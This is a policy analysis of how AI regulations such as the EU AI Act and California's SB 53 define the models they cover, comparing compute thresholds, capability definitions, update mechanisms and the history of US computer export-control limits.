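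These counts are uncertain even for existing models, because many developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI lists another 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 but that could be above it. The uncertainty is larger at lower thresholds. When the Commission published its 10^23 figure, Epoch AI knew of at least 201 models above it and 126 more that might be, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

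The number of models the AI Act covers will also differ from the forecast. Some models are sold only outside the EU, and video generators may not count as general-purpose, which would make the real number lower. But the forecast relies on a database of notable models, so it leaves out obscure ones. It also leaves out models that other firms have modified so heavily that those firms take on the duties themselves.

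### Three objections

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold can miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B may be an example. It used about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold of 10^25, but in Epoch AI's tests its benchmark scores were those expected of a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25. This gap is smaller than the average error of Epoch's method, so the case alone is weak evidence. DeepSeek-V2 had a larger gap, scoring like a model trained with 4.6 times its actual compute.

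A compute threshold can cover too many models and still miss capable ones. Raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 would release dozens of unremarkable models from the extra duties, but it would also release efficient models that can do what only much larger models could do a few years ago. Lowering it would cover more of those efficient models, but also more unremarkable ones. No single number can solve both problems, because the amount of compute needed for a given ability keeps changing.

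A model can become more useful and more dangerous after training ends, and training compute does not measure this added capability. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that users can have a model reason for longer or make repeated attempts, connect it to tools and memory, or compress it to run on ordinary computers. Neither the European nor the Californian threshold counts inference compute, the compute used when people run a model.

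A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it makes 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each and keeps the best, it needs 10,000 times as much. None of this compute affects the model's legal status, but the same attempts would count toward the threshold if the developer later trained the model on them. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of using AI at a given level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that no other transformative technology has become cheaper so quickly.

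Heavy use of compute at run time has already weakened the link between training compute and test scores. Epoch AI does not use test scores to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because these models use so much compute at run time.

Adding inference compute to the threshold would not work well, however. Users decide how long to run a model, so the total is unknown when the developer has to decide whether the law applies, and measuring it afterwards would mean monitoring what customers do. A drafter can address the problem more easily in the testing duty by requiring the developer to test a covered model with the tools and running time that customers will be able to give it. This would still not cover a model below the threshold that becomes dangerous in use, so regulators need another way to reach it.

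The threshold covers some ordinary models. Epoch AI's list includes Mistral Large, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations, and a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco at the same level. Grok 4 used about 45 times as much. Providers of models at this level still have to notify the Commission, evaluate their models and report serious incidents, or gather evidence for an exception. Each model also adds to the regulator's work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. The median forecast of 77 models by the end of the year would mean about two models per person, and 165 would mean between four and five.

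### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds reply that compute was meant to identify models for closer examination, not to settle which ones are dangerous. Kumar and Manning, citing earlier work by Heim and Koessler, describe it as a first filter. Ansari thinks training thresholds miss much of what now makes a model capable, but still considers them useful as a first filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, calls thresholds "imperfect but necessary tools". It adds that legislators should be able to replace the metric as well as the number.

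Using a compute threshold as a first filter answers the objections to it only if the law has a second stage, as it does in the EU. The Commission can exempt a model above the threshold that is not among the most advanced, and can designate one below it that is. But the duties apply as soon as a model crosses the threshold, so the provider of an ordinary model has to comply until the Commission has considered its arguments. Because the largest training runs now far exceed the threshold, requests for exemptions could become routine, although the guidelines describe them as exceptional.

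California's compute threshold alone determines whether a model is covered. A developer can't get a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations exempted by arguing that it is unremarkable, and officials can't add a dangerous model trained with 8 × 10^25. This inflexibility matters less than it would in the EU, because California's duties are mostly to publish and report, and its threshold is ten times higher.

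The two examples suggest that, as a rule of thumb, crossing a compute threshold can reasonably trigger light duties, such as notifying a regulator and reporting incidents, because wrongly covering an ordinary model then burdens its developer little. Heavier duties, such as independent audits, should depend on a closer assessment of the model itself. The AI Act could have separated the two kinds of duty by requiring notification at 10^25 and starting the other duties only after the Commission had accepted the classification or a short deadline had passed.

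### Tying the threshold to the largest model

A relative threshold moves with the frontier. In Kumar and Manning's version, a regulator could fix the threshold for three months at a time, covering any new model within a factor of ten of the largest that existed at the start of the period. Epoch AI also uses a relative definition in its data, counting a model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute when it came out.

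A threshold set at a factor of ten would catch a stable number of new models, with a median of 14 to 16 a year, which makes it easier for a regulator to plan its staff. A factor of about 30 would catch 20 to 24 a year, and a factor of about three would catch 6 to 8. The 90% range for a factor of ten is still 6 to 35, so the actual number could be well above or below the median.

Relative thresholds have a serious weakness where the danger depends on what a model can do, not on how it compares with others. If the largest known run used 5 × 10^26, a threshold of a tenth of that would be 5 × 10^25, which by Epoch AI's estimates would cover Grok 3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.5. If one company then trained a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold would rise tenfold, and a new model as large as any of those three would be exempt, even though a model of that size would be no safer than before. Judging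 each model at its release, as Epoch AI does, at least keeps existing models covered.

Developers also need to know where the line is, and their competitors rarely publish their compute. The regulator would have to collect the figures and announce the result. The Commission is well placed to do this, because each notification under Article 52 has to include the provider's estimate. A clause that deals with both problems might read:

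> This section applies to a model if its training compute exceeds the lower of 10^27 FLOP and one tenth of the figure that the regulator had most recently published when training began.

The developer then knows the threshold before it starts training, and one very large training run elsewhere can't raise the threshold above 10^27. The cap will also become outdated, but more slowly than a fixed threshold of 10^25. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 27 models will be above 10^27 by the end of 2028.

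### Combining several criteria

The AI Act uses several criteria together to designate models below the threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions the number of users, scalability and access to tools. The recital reproduced in *Chapter V*, a guide to the Act by the law firm Hannes Snellman, adds the quality or size of the training data, the kinds of input and output, and the model's level of autonomy. These criteria can catch a distilled model, or a model of modest size that is dangerous because it can operate other software.

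The criteria are hard to use before a model's release. Nobody knows at that point how many users it will have, so a test based on users can't trigger duties that apply before release. The criteria also have no weights, which leaves the outcome to the official who applies them. The Act limits this discretion a little by presuming that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

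Drafters can also combine criteria by setting a lower compute threshold for models in a dangerous field. Executive Order 14110 did this for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which had to be reported above 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the general threshold. Epoch AI searched for biology models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found none, so the AI Act's presumption would not cover biology models even if they counted as general-purpose.

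### Revenue and spending

A developer's revenue shows whether the developer can afford compliance staff and audits, but it indicates little about what its models can do. A revenue test alone would cover every model a large company makes, including trivial ones. California therefore uses compute to identify the models its law covers and revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties.

The main gap in California's $500 million revenue test is that it misses well-funded laboratories with no product to sell. Such a laboratory could raise several billion dollars and train one of the largest models in the world without reaching the threshold, because investment isn't revenue. The FRONTIER Act's spending test would cover it. California's test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, which delays the heavier duties for a company whose sales have just risen sharply.

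A spending threshold covers fewer models as computing gets cheaper, whereas a fixed compute threshold covers more as training runs grow. The RAISE Act originally had a $100 million cost test in addition to its threshold of 10^26 operations. At half their peak speed, H100 chips need about 56 million chip-hours for 10^26 operations. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the run costs $112 million and the model is covered. At $1.50 an hour, the same run costs $84 million and the model is exempt. The number of models covered would have depended on whether prices fell faster than training runs grew.

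## Defining AI capabilities in words

A law can define the AI it covers by what the AI can do or what it is for, instead of by a numerical threshold. Such a definition does not need recalculating as training runs grow, but officials and firms have to judge which models and systems fit it. The table shows four designs.

| Design | Example | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| List of techniques | AI Act, 2021 draft | "software that is developed with one or more of the techniques" in an annex |
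| Function | AI Act, "AI system" | A system that infers "how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
| Comparison with the best models | AI Act, "high-impact capabilities" | Capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models |
| Dangerous abilities | Executive Order 14110, since revoked | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |

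### From a list of techniques to "AI system"

The annex to the 2021 draft listed three groups of techniques: machine learning; approaches based on logic and stored knowledge, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, including search and optimisation. The draft would have let the Commission add similar techniques by delegated act. According to *LLMs meet the AI Act* (Pagallo, 2025), the Commission wanted a definition "as technology neutral and future proof as possible".

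The list stayed up to date during the negotiations. It covered ChatGPT from the start, because its entry for machine learning mentioned deep learning. But it covered too much. A 1990s chess program that searches possible moves and scores each position by rules its programmer wrote would have counted as AI, and so would a good deal of ordinary statistical software.

In December 2022 the Council dropped the statistical group of techniques from the definition. In June 2023 Parliament removed techniques altogether and asked for the definition to be closely aligned with the work of international organisations. In practice that meant the OECD, which was then revising its own definition.

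| Date | Text | Objectives | Outputs named | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | None |
| April 2021 | Commission draft | Human-defined | The same, plus content | Three groups in an annex |
| December 2022 | Council position | A given set | The same, plus content | Machine learning, logic and knowledge |
| June 2023 | Parliament position | Explicit or implicit | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | None |
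| November 2023 | OECD, revised | Explicit or implicit | The same, plus content | None |
| June 2024 | AI Act | Explicit or implicit | The same, plus content | None |

The OECD adopted its revised definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023, 31 days before the AI Act's negotiators reached their deal. If they had finished that summer and copied the OECD's wording at the time, the Act's definition would now require "human-defined objectives". That phrase suits a program whose author wrote down its goal, but fits badly with a model that learns its goals from training data.

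Waiting for the OECD's revision left the definition of "AI system", which sets the scope of the EU's whole AI Act, unsettled until the last weeks of negotiation, after months of bargaining over the duties attached to it. The EU could accept this because the Commission takes part in the OECD's work and most EU countries are OECD members, so the negotiators could anticipate the revision. A legislature that isn't involved in the OECD's work would do better to write its own definition and align it later.

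Like the American statute that copied the 2019 text, the Act will keep its wording if the OECD revises again.

Without a list, the word "infers" has to separate AI from other software. According to a recital, the definition should not cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Many firms still could not tell whether their products counted, and in February 2025 the Commission issued guidelines that exclude basic data processing and some older problem-solving methods, with a rule-based chess program as an example. The guidelines are not binding, and they in effect contain another list of techniques, this time ones that do not count as AI.

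### General models and dangerous models

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do many distinct tasks. The European Commission decided that it could not list the tasks, because models and their uses vary too much. Its guidelines therefore combine a low compute threshold with a test of what the model produces, mainly language. The Commission focuses on language because, in its view, language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason more than any other kind of output does.

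The Commission's test for general-purpose models works badly for biology. The company EvolutionaryScale trained its model ESM3 on protein data and used it to design a fluorescent protein quite unlike any known natural one. ESM3 fails the test because it produces proteins rather than language. Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk, so a narrow model is excluded from that category however dangerous it is.

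*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that this obstructs the purpose of the rules. Recital 110 of the Act lists lower barriers to developing weapons, including biological ones, as a systemic risk, which suggests that legislators were concerned with more than language.

The guidelines make one exception, under which a model that fails the test still counts if it performs a wide range of distinct tasks well. Whether ESM3 does so depends on how finely one divides tasks. A biologist would see predicting a protein's shape, designing an enzyme and designing an antibody as three tasks, but a regulator could easily see them as one.

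A list of dangerous abilities should make it unnecessary to argue about whether a model is general, but Executive Order 14110 required generality too. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model included broad training data and usefulness in a wide range of contexts, so a specialised biology model could fall outside it. The order covered such models only through a separate compute threshold. A drafter worried about weapons should name the ability without also requiring generality.

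### A bar that rises by itself

The level of capability that counts as "high-impact" is not fixed. The European Commission expects it to change as models improve, and assesses whether a model is among the most advanced at the time its provider notifies the Commission.

Suppose a model released in March can guide a novice through a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus, and no other model does this better. By December, five other models are better at this and at everything else. The March model can still do what it could before, but as the definition is worded, it no longer has high-impact capabilities.

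The definition lets a model leave the class more easily than the procedure does. A provider can present arguments when it notifies the Commission, and the provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months. Neither route suits a provider whose model was among the best when it notified and has since fallen behind. The Act does not set out how such a model leaves the class, so its provider would have to argue that the classification had lapsed by itself.

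Letting the duties lapse may be reasonable if anyone can use five better models that are just as easy to misuse. The March model then adds little to the danger, and a regulator with few staff should spend its time on the new ones. But the developers of the better models may have trained them to refuse questions about the virus, because the law requires them to reduce the risk. If the March model's developer no longer has to maintain its safeguards, people who want help with the virus will turn to that model.

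The case for releasing developers from their duties is therefore stronger for some duties than for others. A developer can reasonably stop looking for new dangers in an old model after a while, but it should keep up the safeguards and go on reporting serious incidents for as long as the model can do harm.

A drafter can get this result by letting models enter the class by comparison but leave it only by decision:

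> A model to which this section applies stays subject to it until the regulator finds that the model no longer presents the risk.

The regulator could then consider whether better models are available for misuse and whether society has gained defences, such as a vaccine or a software patch.

An analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu suggests a milder solution for the AI Act: the Commission could announce that it will enforce the extra duties only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. An overtaken model would stay in the class, but its provider would have less to do. As the virus example shows, much would depend on which risks count as specific to the frontier.

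The comparison also creates a problem for models below the 10^25 figure. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model has systemic risk from the moment it has high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute. A provider with an unusually efficient model would have to work out for itself whether it matches its competitors' best models, some of which may be unreleased. The Commission is supposed to specify, by delegated act, the tools for measuring this. In February 2026 it planned to put the review of the compute threshold ahead of the systemic-risk criteria, according to an internal note seen by MLex and described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

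Some lawyers think advanced capabilities alone should not be enough to classify a model as having systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets the Act as also requiring that the model present such a risk, which a model with near-perfect guardrails might not. The Act gives this interpretation some support, since it lets providers argue that a model presents no systemic risk. But the Commission is right on policy not to count safeguards, because a provider whose good safeguards took its model out of the class would lose the duty to maintain them.

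### A year behind the best

Definitions of "frontier AI" differ in how capable a model must be relative to the best models available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several large developers founded in 2023, initially limited the term to models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Companies that signed safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 used "match or exceed", as the AI Act does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent checks on developers, also includes general-purpose models and systems that trail the best by up to a year.

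If the rule covers models up to a year behind the best, the March model is still covered in December, and its developer has a rough idea of when coverage will end. To apply the rule, a regulator would compare a model with the best one from twelve months earlier. If the older model performs better, the model being tested is more than a year behind.

Defining a class of AI models as those up to a year behind the best one requires a common measure of ability, but models often rank differently in coding and in biology. The faster the field moves, the weaker the models at the bottom of the class are compared with those at the top. If the best score on a test doubles every six months, a model exactly a year behind has a quarter of the best score. If it doubles every four months, the model has an eighth.

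Brundage and colleagues recommend a basic level of audit for all frontier AI, and want the leading companies to move to a stricter one soon. The audits would cover the whole company, including its security and the systems it uses only internally. This would reduce the problem of models dropping out of the scheme, because a company that keeps producing advanced models would stay within it even when one of its older models falls behind.

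Including systems as well as models also closes a gap. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* explains that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) identifies a gap in the AI Act, whose systemic-risk duties apply to models. A firm that builds a product on a model with systemic risk has only transparency duties unless the product's use is high-risk.

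The year's allowance comes from a proposal for auditors and has few equivalents in legislation, which most often uses compute as the test, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*.

### Designating one model at a time

The AI Act also lets the Commission designate a particular model, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. The model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to high-impact capabilities, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII, such as the number of users.

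A developer can apply a one-year rule itself, at least roughly, but it cannot predict a designation by the Commission. Carey points out that the Act does not make clear whether the Commission must consider every criterion or may choose among them. But designation lets the Commission respond to a danger that nobody described in advance. The capabilities test still refers to the most advanced models, so its threshold also rises as they improve. The "impact" test is broader, because a modest model with millions of users might meet it.

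The extra duties for a model designated in this way start when the Commission informs the provider, so a dangerous model can be on the market for months without them. To have a designation lifted, a provider has to give "objective, detailed and new reasons", which might well include that better models have overtaken the designated one.

There is no confirmed case of the Commission using this power. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's questions and answers on general-purpose models explain how designation works, but neither they nor its online copy of Article 52 names a designated model. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026,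 three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect.

### What counts as a safety component

A drafter can also describe AI by its purpose. Under the AI Act, an AI system inside a regulated product is high-risk if it is a "safety component" and the product's own law requires an outside assessment. The 2024 text covered any component that "fulfils a safety function" or whose failure endangers people or property. It did not define "safety function", so firms could argue either way about whether much of the AI that helps run a product was a safety component.

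Legislators feared that the high-risk class would grow beyond what the risks justified. The European Union's Digital Omnibus kept both kinds of component but specified that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A recital excludes systems that only help users, improve performance or efficiency, automate tasks, add convenience or check quality for reasons unrelated to safety.

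The effect is easiest to see with two invented products:

| Component | 2024 definition | 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Lift software that sends cars to busy floors to shorten waiting | Unclear, because nobody had defined a safety function | Not a safety component, if separate controls protect passengers when it fails |
| Gas boiler software that adjusts the mix of gas and air to save fuel | Safety component, if a fault could produce carbon monoxide | Safety component, for the same reason |

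The change is limited, as the boiler shows. The boiler software qualifies because its failure is dangerous, even though saving fuel improves performance. A maker who reads only the recital might conclude that the software is exempt, because the recital explains only what a safety function is. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) also interprets the change as exempting functions that assist users or optimise performance only if their failure creates no health or safety risk.

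Mayer Brown also summarises draft guidance that the Commission published in May 2026, two months before the new definition became law. Under the draft guidance, safety functions include supervising another system and monitoring for harmful situations or maintenance needs. Software that checks a lift's cables for wear would probably qualify.

The new wording gives providers some influence over the result, because they determine the intended purpose. The provider of a camera that stops lift doors from closing on people could present it as a convenience for passengers carrying luggage. The Act limits this by counting sales material and technical documentation as evidence of purpose, so a provider cannot easily advertise the camera as a safety device and tell the authorities it isn't one. The rule on dangerous failures also covers the camera, whatever its stated purpose, if no other mechanism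 protects people in the doorway.

### Certainty and durability

Carey mainly objects that "systemic risk" is too vague to provide legal certainty. In finance, the term usually refers to failures that spread from one institution to the rest of the system. The AI Act extends it to harms that arise when people use models, including harm to "society as a whole". Carey also calls the definition of high-impact capabilities recursive, and objects that the compute figure doesn't show which risks the law is meant to prevent. Much of the meaning then comes from the code of practice, which model developers helped to write.

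This is a fair criticism of how the Act selects models, but less so of what it asks providers to do. Companies that sign the final code know what to test for, because it names four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Carey, writing about drafts of the code, also objected that they made assessing risks to fundamental rights optional, and the final list does not include those risks.

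More exact rules fail in other ways. Pagallo recalls that the EU's e-money directive of 2000 soon became obsolete as services such as PayPal appeared, and the EU had to replace it in 2009. Carey gives the example of an EU rule that set the mesh size of fishing nets to let small fish escape. Scientists later questioned catching the large fish, because that removes the ones most likely to produce large offspring. The rule was clear to crews, but it may have been harming the stocks it was meant to protect.

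How much vagueness is acceptable depends on who has to apply the words first. A vague test is tolerable when the Commission decides and the provider's duties start afterwards, as with designation, because the provider does not have to guess. It is much harder to defend when a provider must classify its own model and risks a fine for getting it wrong, as with an efficient model trained with fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations. In that situation, a drafter can let the regulator use the test to classify models without requiring providers to apply it themselves.

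A definition that names a dangerous ability lasts longer than one that compares a model with others, and is usually clearer. A law could cover any model that "gives a person without training in biology substantial help in making a virus that could cause a pandemic", and such a model would stay covered even after a competitor released a better one. The developer still needs to know which test shows "substantial help". It cannot run that test before the model exists, so duties during training have to depend on something else, such as compute. A list of abilities also covers only the dangers its drafters thought of, which is a good reason to also include a power to designate other models.

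## Giving someone the power to update the rule

A legislature can correct an outdated figure or definition by amending the law. It can also authorise someone else to correct it, or at least require someone to report when a correction is due.

### Seven instruments

The table lists the main instruments from the strongest to the weakest.

| Instrument | Who acts | Time it takes | Who can block it | What it may change |
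|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment by the legislature | In the EU, Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Eight months for the Digital Omnibus, often years | Parliament or the Council | Anything the constitution or treaties allow |
| Delegated act | Commission | Drafting, then usually three to six months | Parliament or the Council | Non-essential parts of the law, where the law says so |
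| Implementing act | Commission | No fixed period | Usually a committee of national governments | The conditions for applying the law, but not its text |
| Agency rule (US) | A federal or state agency | Weeks to years | Courts and the legislature | Whatever the statute leaves to the agency |
| Guidelines | Commission | Three months for the general-purpose model guidelines, from consultation to publication | Nobody, though courts may disagree with them | The regulator's reading of the law |
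| Code of practice | Companies, outside experts and the AI Office | Nine months for the general-purpose code | Any company can refuse to sign | How signatories show that they comply |
| Mandatory review | Commission or a state department | The law sets the date | Nobody | Nothing by itself |

Vetoes explain only some of the delays, because guidelines also come late and nobody can block them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records that the Commission's guidance on reporting serious incidents was due in August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September but had not published the final version when the omnibus passed.

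How easily a number can be updated also depends on where the drafter puts it. The European Commission could raise its figure for general-purpose models from 10^22 to 10^23 within about three months because the figure appeared only in draft guidelines. The 10^25 compute threshold for systemic risk is in the AI Act, which generally only the legislature can amend. However, according to the Commission's answers to common questions, it can itself adapt this threshold and the list of high-risk uses in Annex III.

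### How a delegated act becomes law

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows a law to give the Commission power to supplement or amend that law's "non-essential elements". The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power, and only the legislature can decide the essential elements.

The treaty does not define "essential", but a 2012 Court of Justice ruling gives some guidance. The court annulled rules on patrols at the EU's sea borders, which the Council had adopted without the full legislative procedure. The rules gave border guards powers over people on ships, and the court held that only the legislature could make political choices of that kind.

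The European Commission's *Article 97*, an online copy of the provision as amended in 2026, sets out the procedure for the AI Act:

1. The Commission consults experts whom each member state designates.
2. It adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Each has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.
4. The act enters into force if neither objects. It can do so earlier if both say they will not object.

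If the Commission adopted a new threshold on 15 January 2027, it could normally take effect in mid-April, or in mid-July after an extension. Parliament can object by a majority of all its members, not just of those voting, and the Council by a qualified majority. Neither can amend the text, and if neither objects, the act takes effect.

The powers last five years at a time. Most run from 1 August 2024 and renew automatically in 2029 unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal at least three months before the term ends. Either can also revoke a power at any time, but acts already in force remain valid.

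The limits on a power can matter more than the procedure for using it. The Commission may add a use to Annex III only if the use falls within one of the annex's eight areas, such as employment or law enforcement, and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. An AI companion for lonely teenagers would be hard to fit into any of these areas, so even with strong evidence of harm, the Commission would probably have to propose a change in the law.

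### A duty to change 10^25 "when necessary"

Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold for systemic risk "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. According to the European Commission's online copy, the developments to consider include better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

Of these two examples, better algorithms are a reason to lower the figure and more efficient chips are a reason to raise it. The clause doesn't indicate which should count for more.

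It is also unclear whether the Commission could stop using compute altogether. It has the power to amend "thresholds" and supplement "benchmarks and indicators", so it could probably add a test score alongside the compute figure. A new law would be a safer way to remove compute.

The public record of the update is short:

- In 2025, MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief governments in September on its plans.
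- In February 2026, the Commission's internal list of priorities included a review of the threshold. Procedural rules for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models came first, according to LexisNexis.
- In April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.
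- In July 2026, the omnibus made 43 numbered changes to the AI Act and left Article 51 alone.
- In November 2026, the Commission's online copy still gave 10^25.

An act adopted in December 2026 would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest, more than two and a half years after the AI Act entered into force.

There are reasons to wait before raising the figure. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the AI Office could not use its enforcement powers over the most advanced models until 2 August 2026. The Office had spent the previous year in technical discussions with their providers, which should help it judge where to set the figure. Raising it at once would also have exempted some firms just after they had paid to comply.

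The delay also has drawbacks. The AI Office can choose to spend little time on an unremarkable model just above the threshold, but that model's provider still has legal duties and cannot rely on the office's leniency. The Commission could also have announced a date for its decision without knowing what it would decide.

### Who can make the Commission act

Under Article 265 TFEU, a member state or another EU institution can sue the Commission for failing to act. It must first call on the Commission to act and give it two months to respond. Companies and individuals have a much narrower right to sue, which would not normally cover a general rule such as a compute threshold.

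Sweden won such a case in 2015. An EU law on biocides, which include disinfectants and insect repellents, had required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 13 December 2013 with criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline and argued that it first needed to assess the impact of the criteria. The EU's General Court rejected this argument because the law set a clear deadline and did not require such an assessment. The Commission did not adopt the criteria until September 2017, and they applied from June 2018, four and a half years after the deadline.

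A government suing over the 10^25 figure would have a harder case. Article 51(3) sets no date, so the government would have to prove that an update had become necessary. EU courts also usually give the Commission wide discretion on technical questions. According to LexisNexis, the Commission may choose when to adopt such acts if the law sets no deadline.

The omnibus shows that EU legislators know how to set a date. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission must adopt its delegated acts on duplicate requirements by 2 August 2027. A similar clause for the threshold could read:

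> By 1 March each year, the Commission shall publish the number of models known to exceed the threshold, and shall either amend the threshold or publish its reasons for keeping it.

A government could then sue over a missed date without proving that the figure was wrong. The Commission could still make a poor decision, but it would have to defend its choice publicly.

### Review clauses

Article 112(1) of the AI Act already requires the Commission to assess each year whether to change the list of banned practices or the uses in Annex III, but this review does not cover the compute threshold. The first review was due in August 2025. The Commission missed that date, according to *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

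The European Commission published its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* in May 2026, about a year after consulting national governments. Most participating governments saw no need to change the bans, and many said the same about Annex III, mainly because the rules were too new to judge. One government suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought other EU laws covered the risk well enough, but marked it for further monitoring.

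According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the review also identified a possible gap in the bans for AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The Commission cannot change the bans by delegated act, so closing that gap required legislation. Bertuzzi reported in March, two months before the review appeared, that lawmakers and governments were already pushing for a ban on such AI in the omnibus negotiations.

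The omnibus may also have made it unclear when the yearly reviews end. They continue until the end of "the period of the delegation of power" in Article 97, but that article now sets two periods, one starting in 2024 and the other in 2026. The first is the sensible reading because it covers the power to change Annex III, but the legislators should have specified it.

California's SB 53 requires a review with a wider scope, but the state's Department of Technology, which conducts it, can only make recommendations. Each year, the department must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. It must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them.

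Because the recommendations cover whole definitions, the department can propose replacing compute with another measure, which the European Commission may not be able to do. But the 10^26 figure changes only if the legislature passes a bill. That doesn't have to take long, since SB 53 went from introduction to signature in under nine months in 2025. The bigger risk is that no legislator takes up the recommendation.

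### Clauses that end a rule

A sunset clause ends a law or a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The five-year terms in Article 97 are a weak version because they renew automatically.

An expiry date does not guarantee that legislators will review the rule. The main US export control law of 1979 had one, and the law was expired from 1994 to 2018, except for some months in 2000 and 2001. Until Congress passed a permanent law, presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers by declaring each year that the emergency continued, so the lapse changed the controls' legal basis far more than their content.

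If a sunset clause lets a compute threshold expire, the firms it covers gain by blocking renewal and have less reason to negotiate. A drafter can avoid this by specifying what applies if nobody acts. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set a new compute threshold from 2027 and kept the original figure if the agency did nothing.

### Thirty years of American limits on computers

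The longest record of governments updating a computing-power threshold comes from US export controls. Until 2006 the unit was MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia.

| Announced | Licence level, civilian buyers | Licence level, military buyers | Months since last change |
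|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS | 2,000 MTOPS | |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 45 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 7 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 6 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 5 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 12 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | The same | 51 |

The president and the Commerce Department could change the licence levels without a new law, but they kept the first levels for almost four years. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would grow roughly 400-fold in the same length of time.

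Congress then slowed the process with a 1997 law, passed after reports that the American company Silicon Graphics had sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The law required exporters to notify the government before selling these countries any machine above 2,000 MTOPS. The president could raise that level only 180 days after reporting to Congress.

Because of the waiting period, new levels could be out of date by the time they took effect. The notification level that President Clinton announced in July 1999 took effect in late January 2000, and within days he announced a higher one. Meanwhile, Apple launched a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, that exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. Apple ran a television advertisement showing the machine surrounded by tanks, and boasted that the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon. In October 2000 Congress cut the waiting period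 to 60 days.

The unit, MTOPS, lasted longer than any of the figures. In December 2000 Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, concluded that controlling individual machines had become ineffective, because buyers could link many ordinary computers into a cluster as powerful as a restricted one. The government still kept MTOPS until 2006, when it switched to a formula that counts 64-bit floating-point operations and gives three times as much weight to processors designed to handle many numbers at once. By 2021 it had raised the limit in the new unit from 0.75 to 70.

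The chip controls of October 2022 needed a new measure much sooner. They covered chips that both reached 4,800 on a scale combining speed and numerical precision and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Within about a month Nvidia announced the A800, which it could sell to China without a licence. The A800 was a version of Nvidia's A100 chip with the same computing performance, but it exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second.

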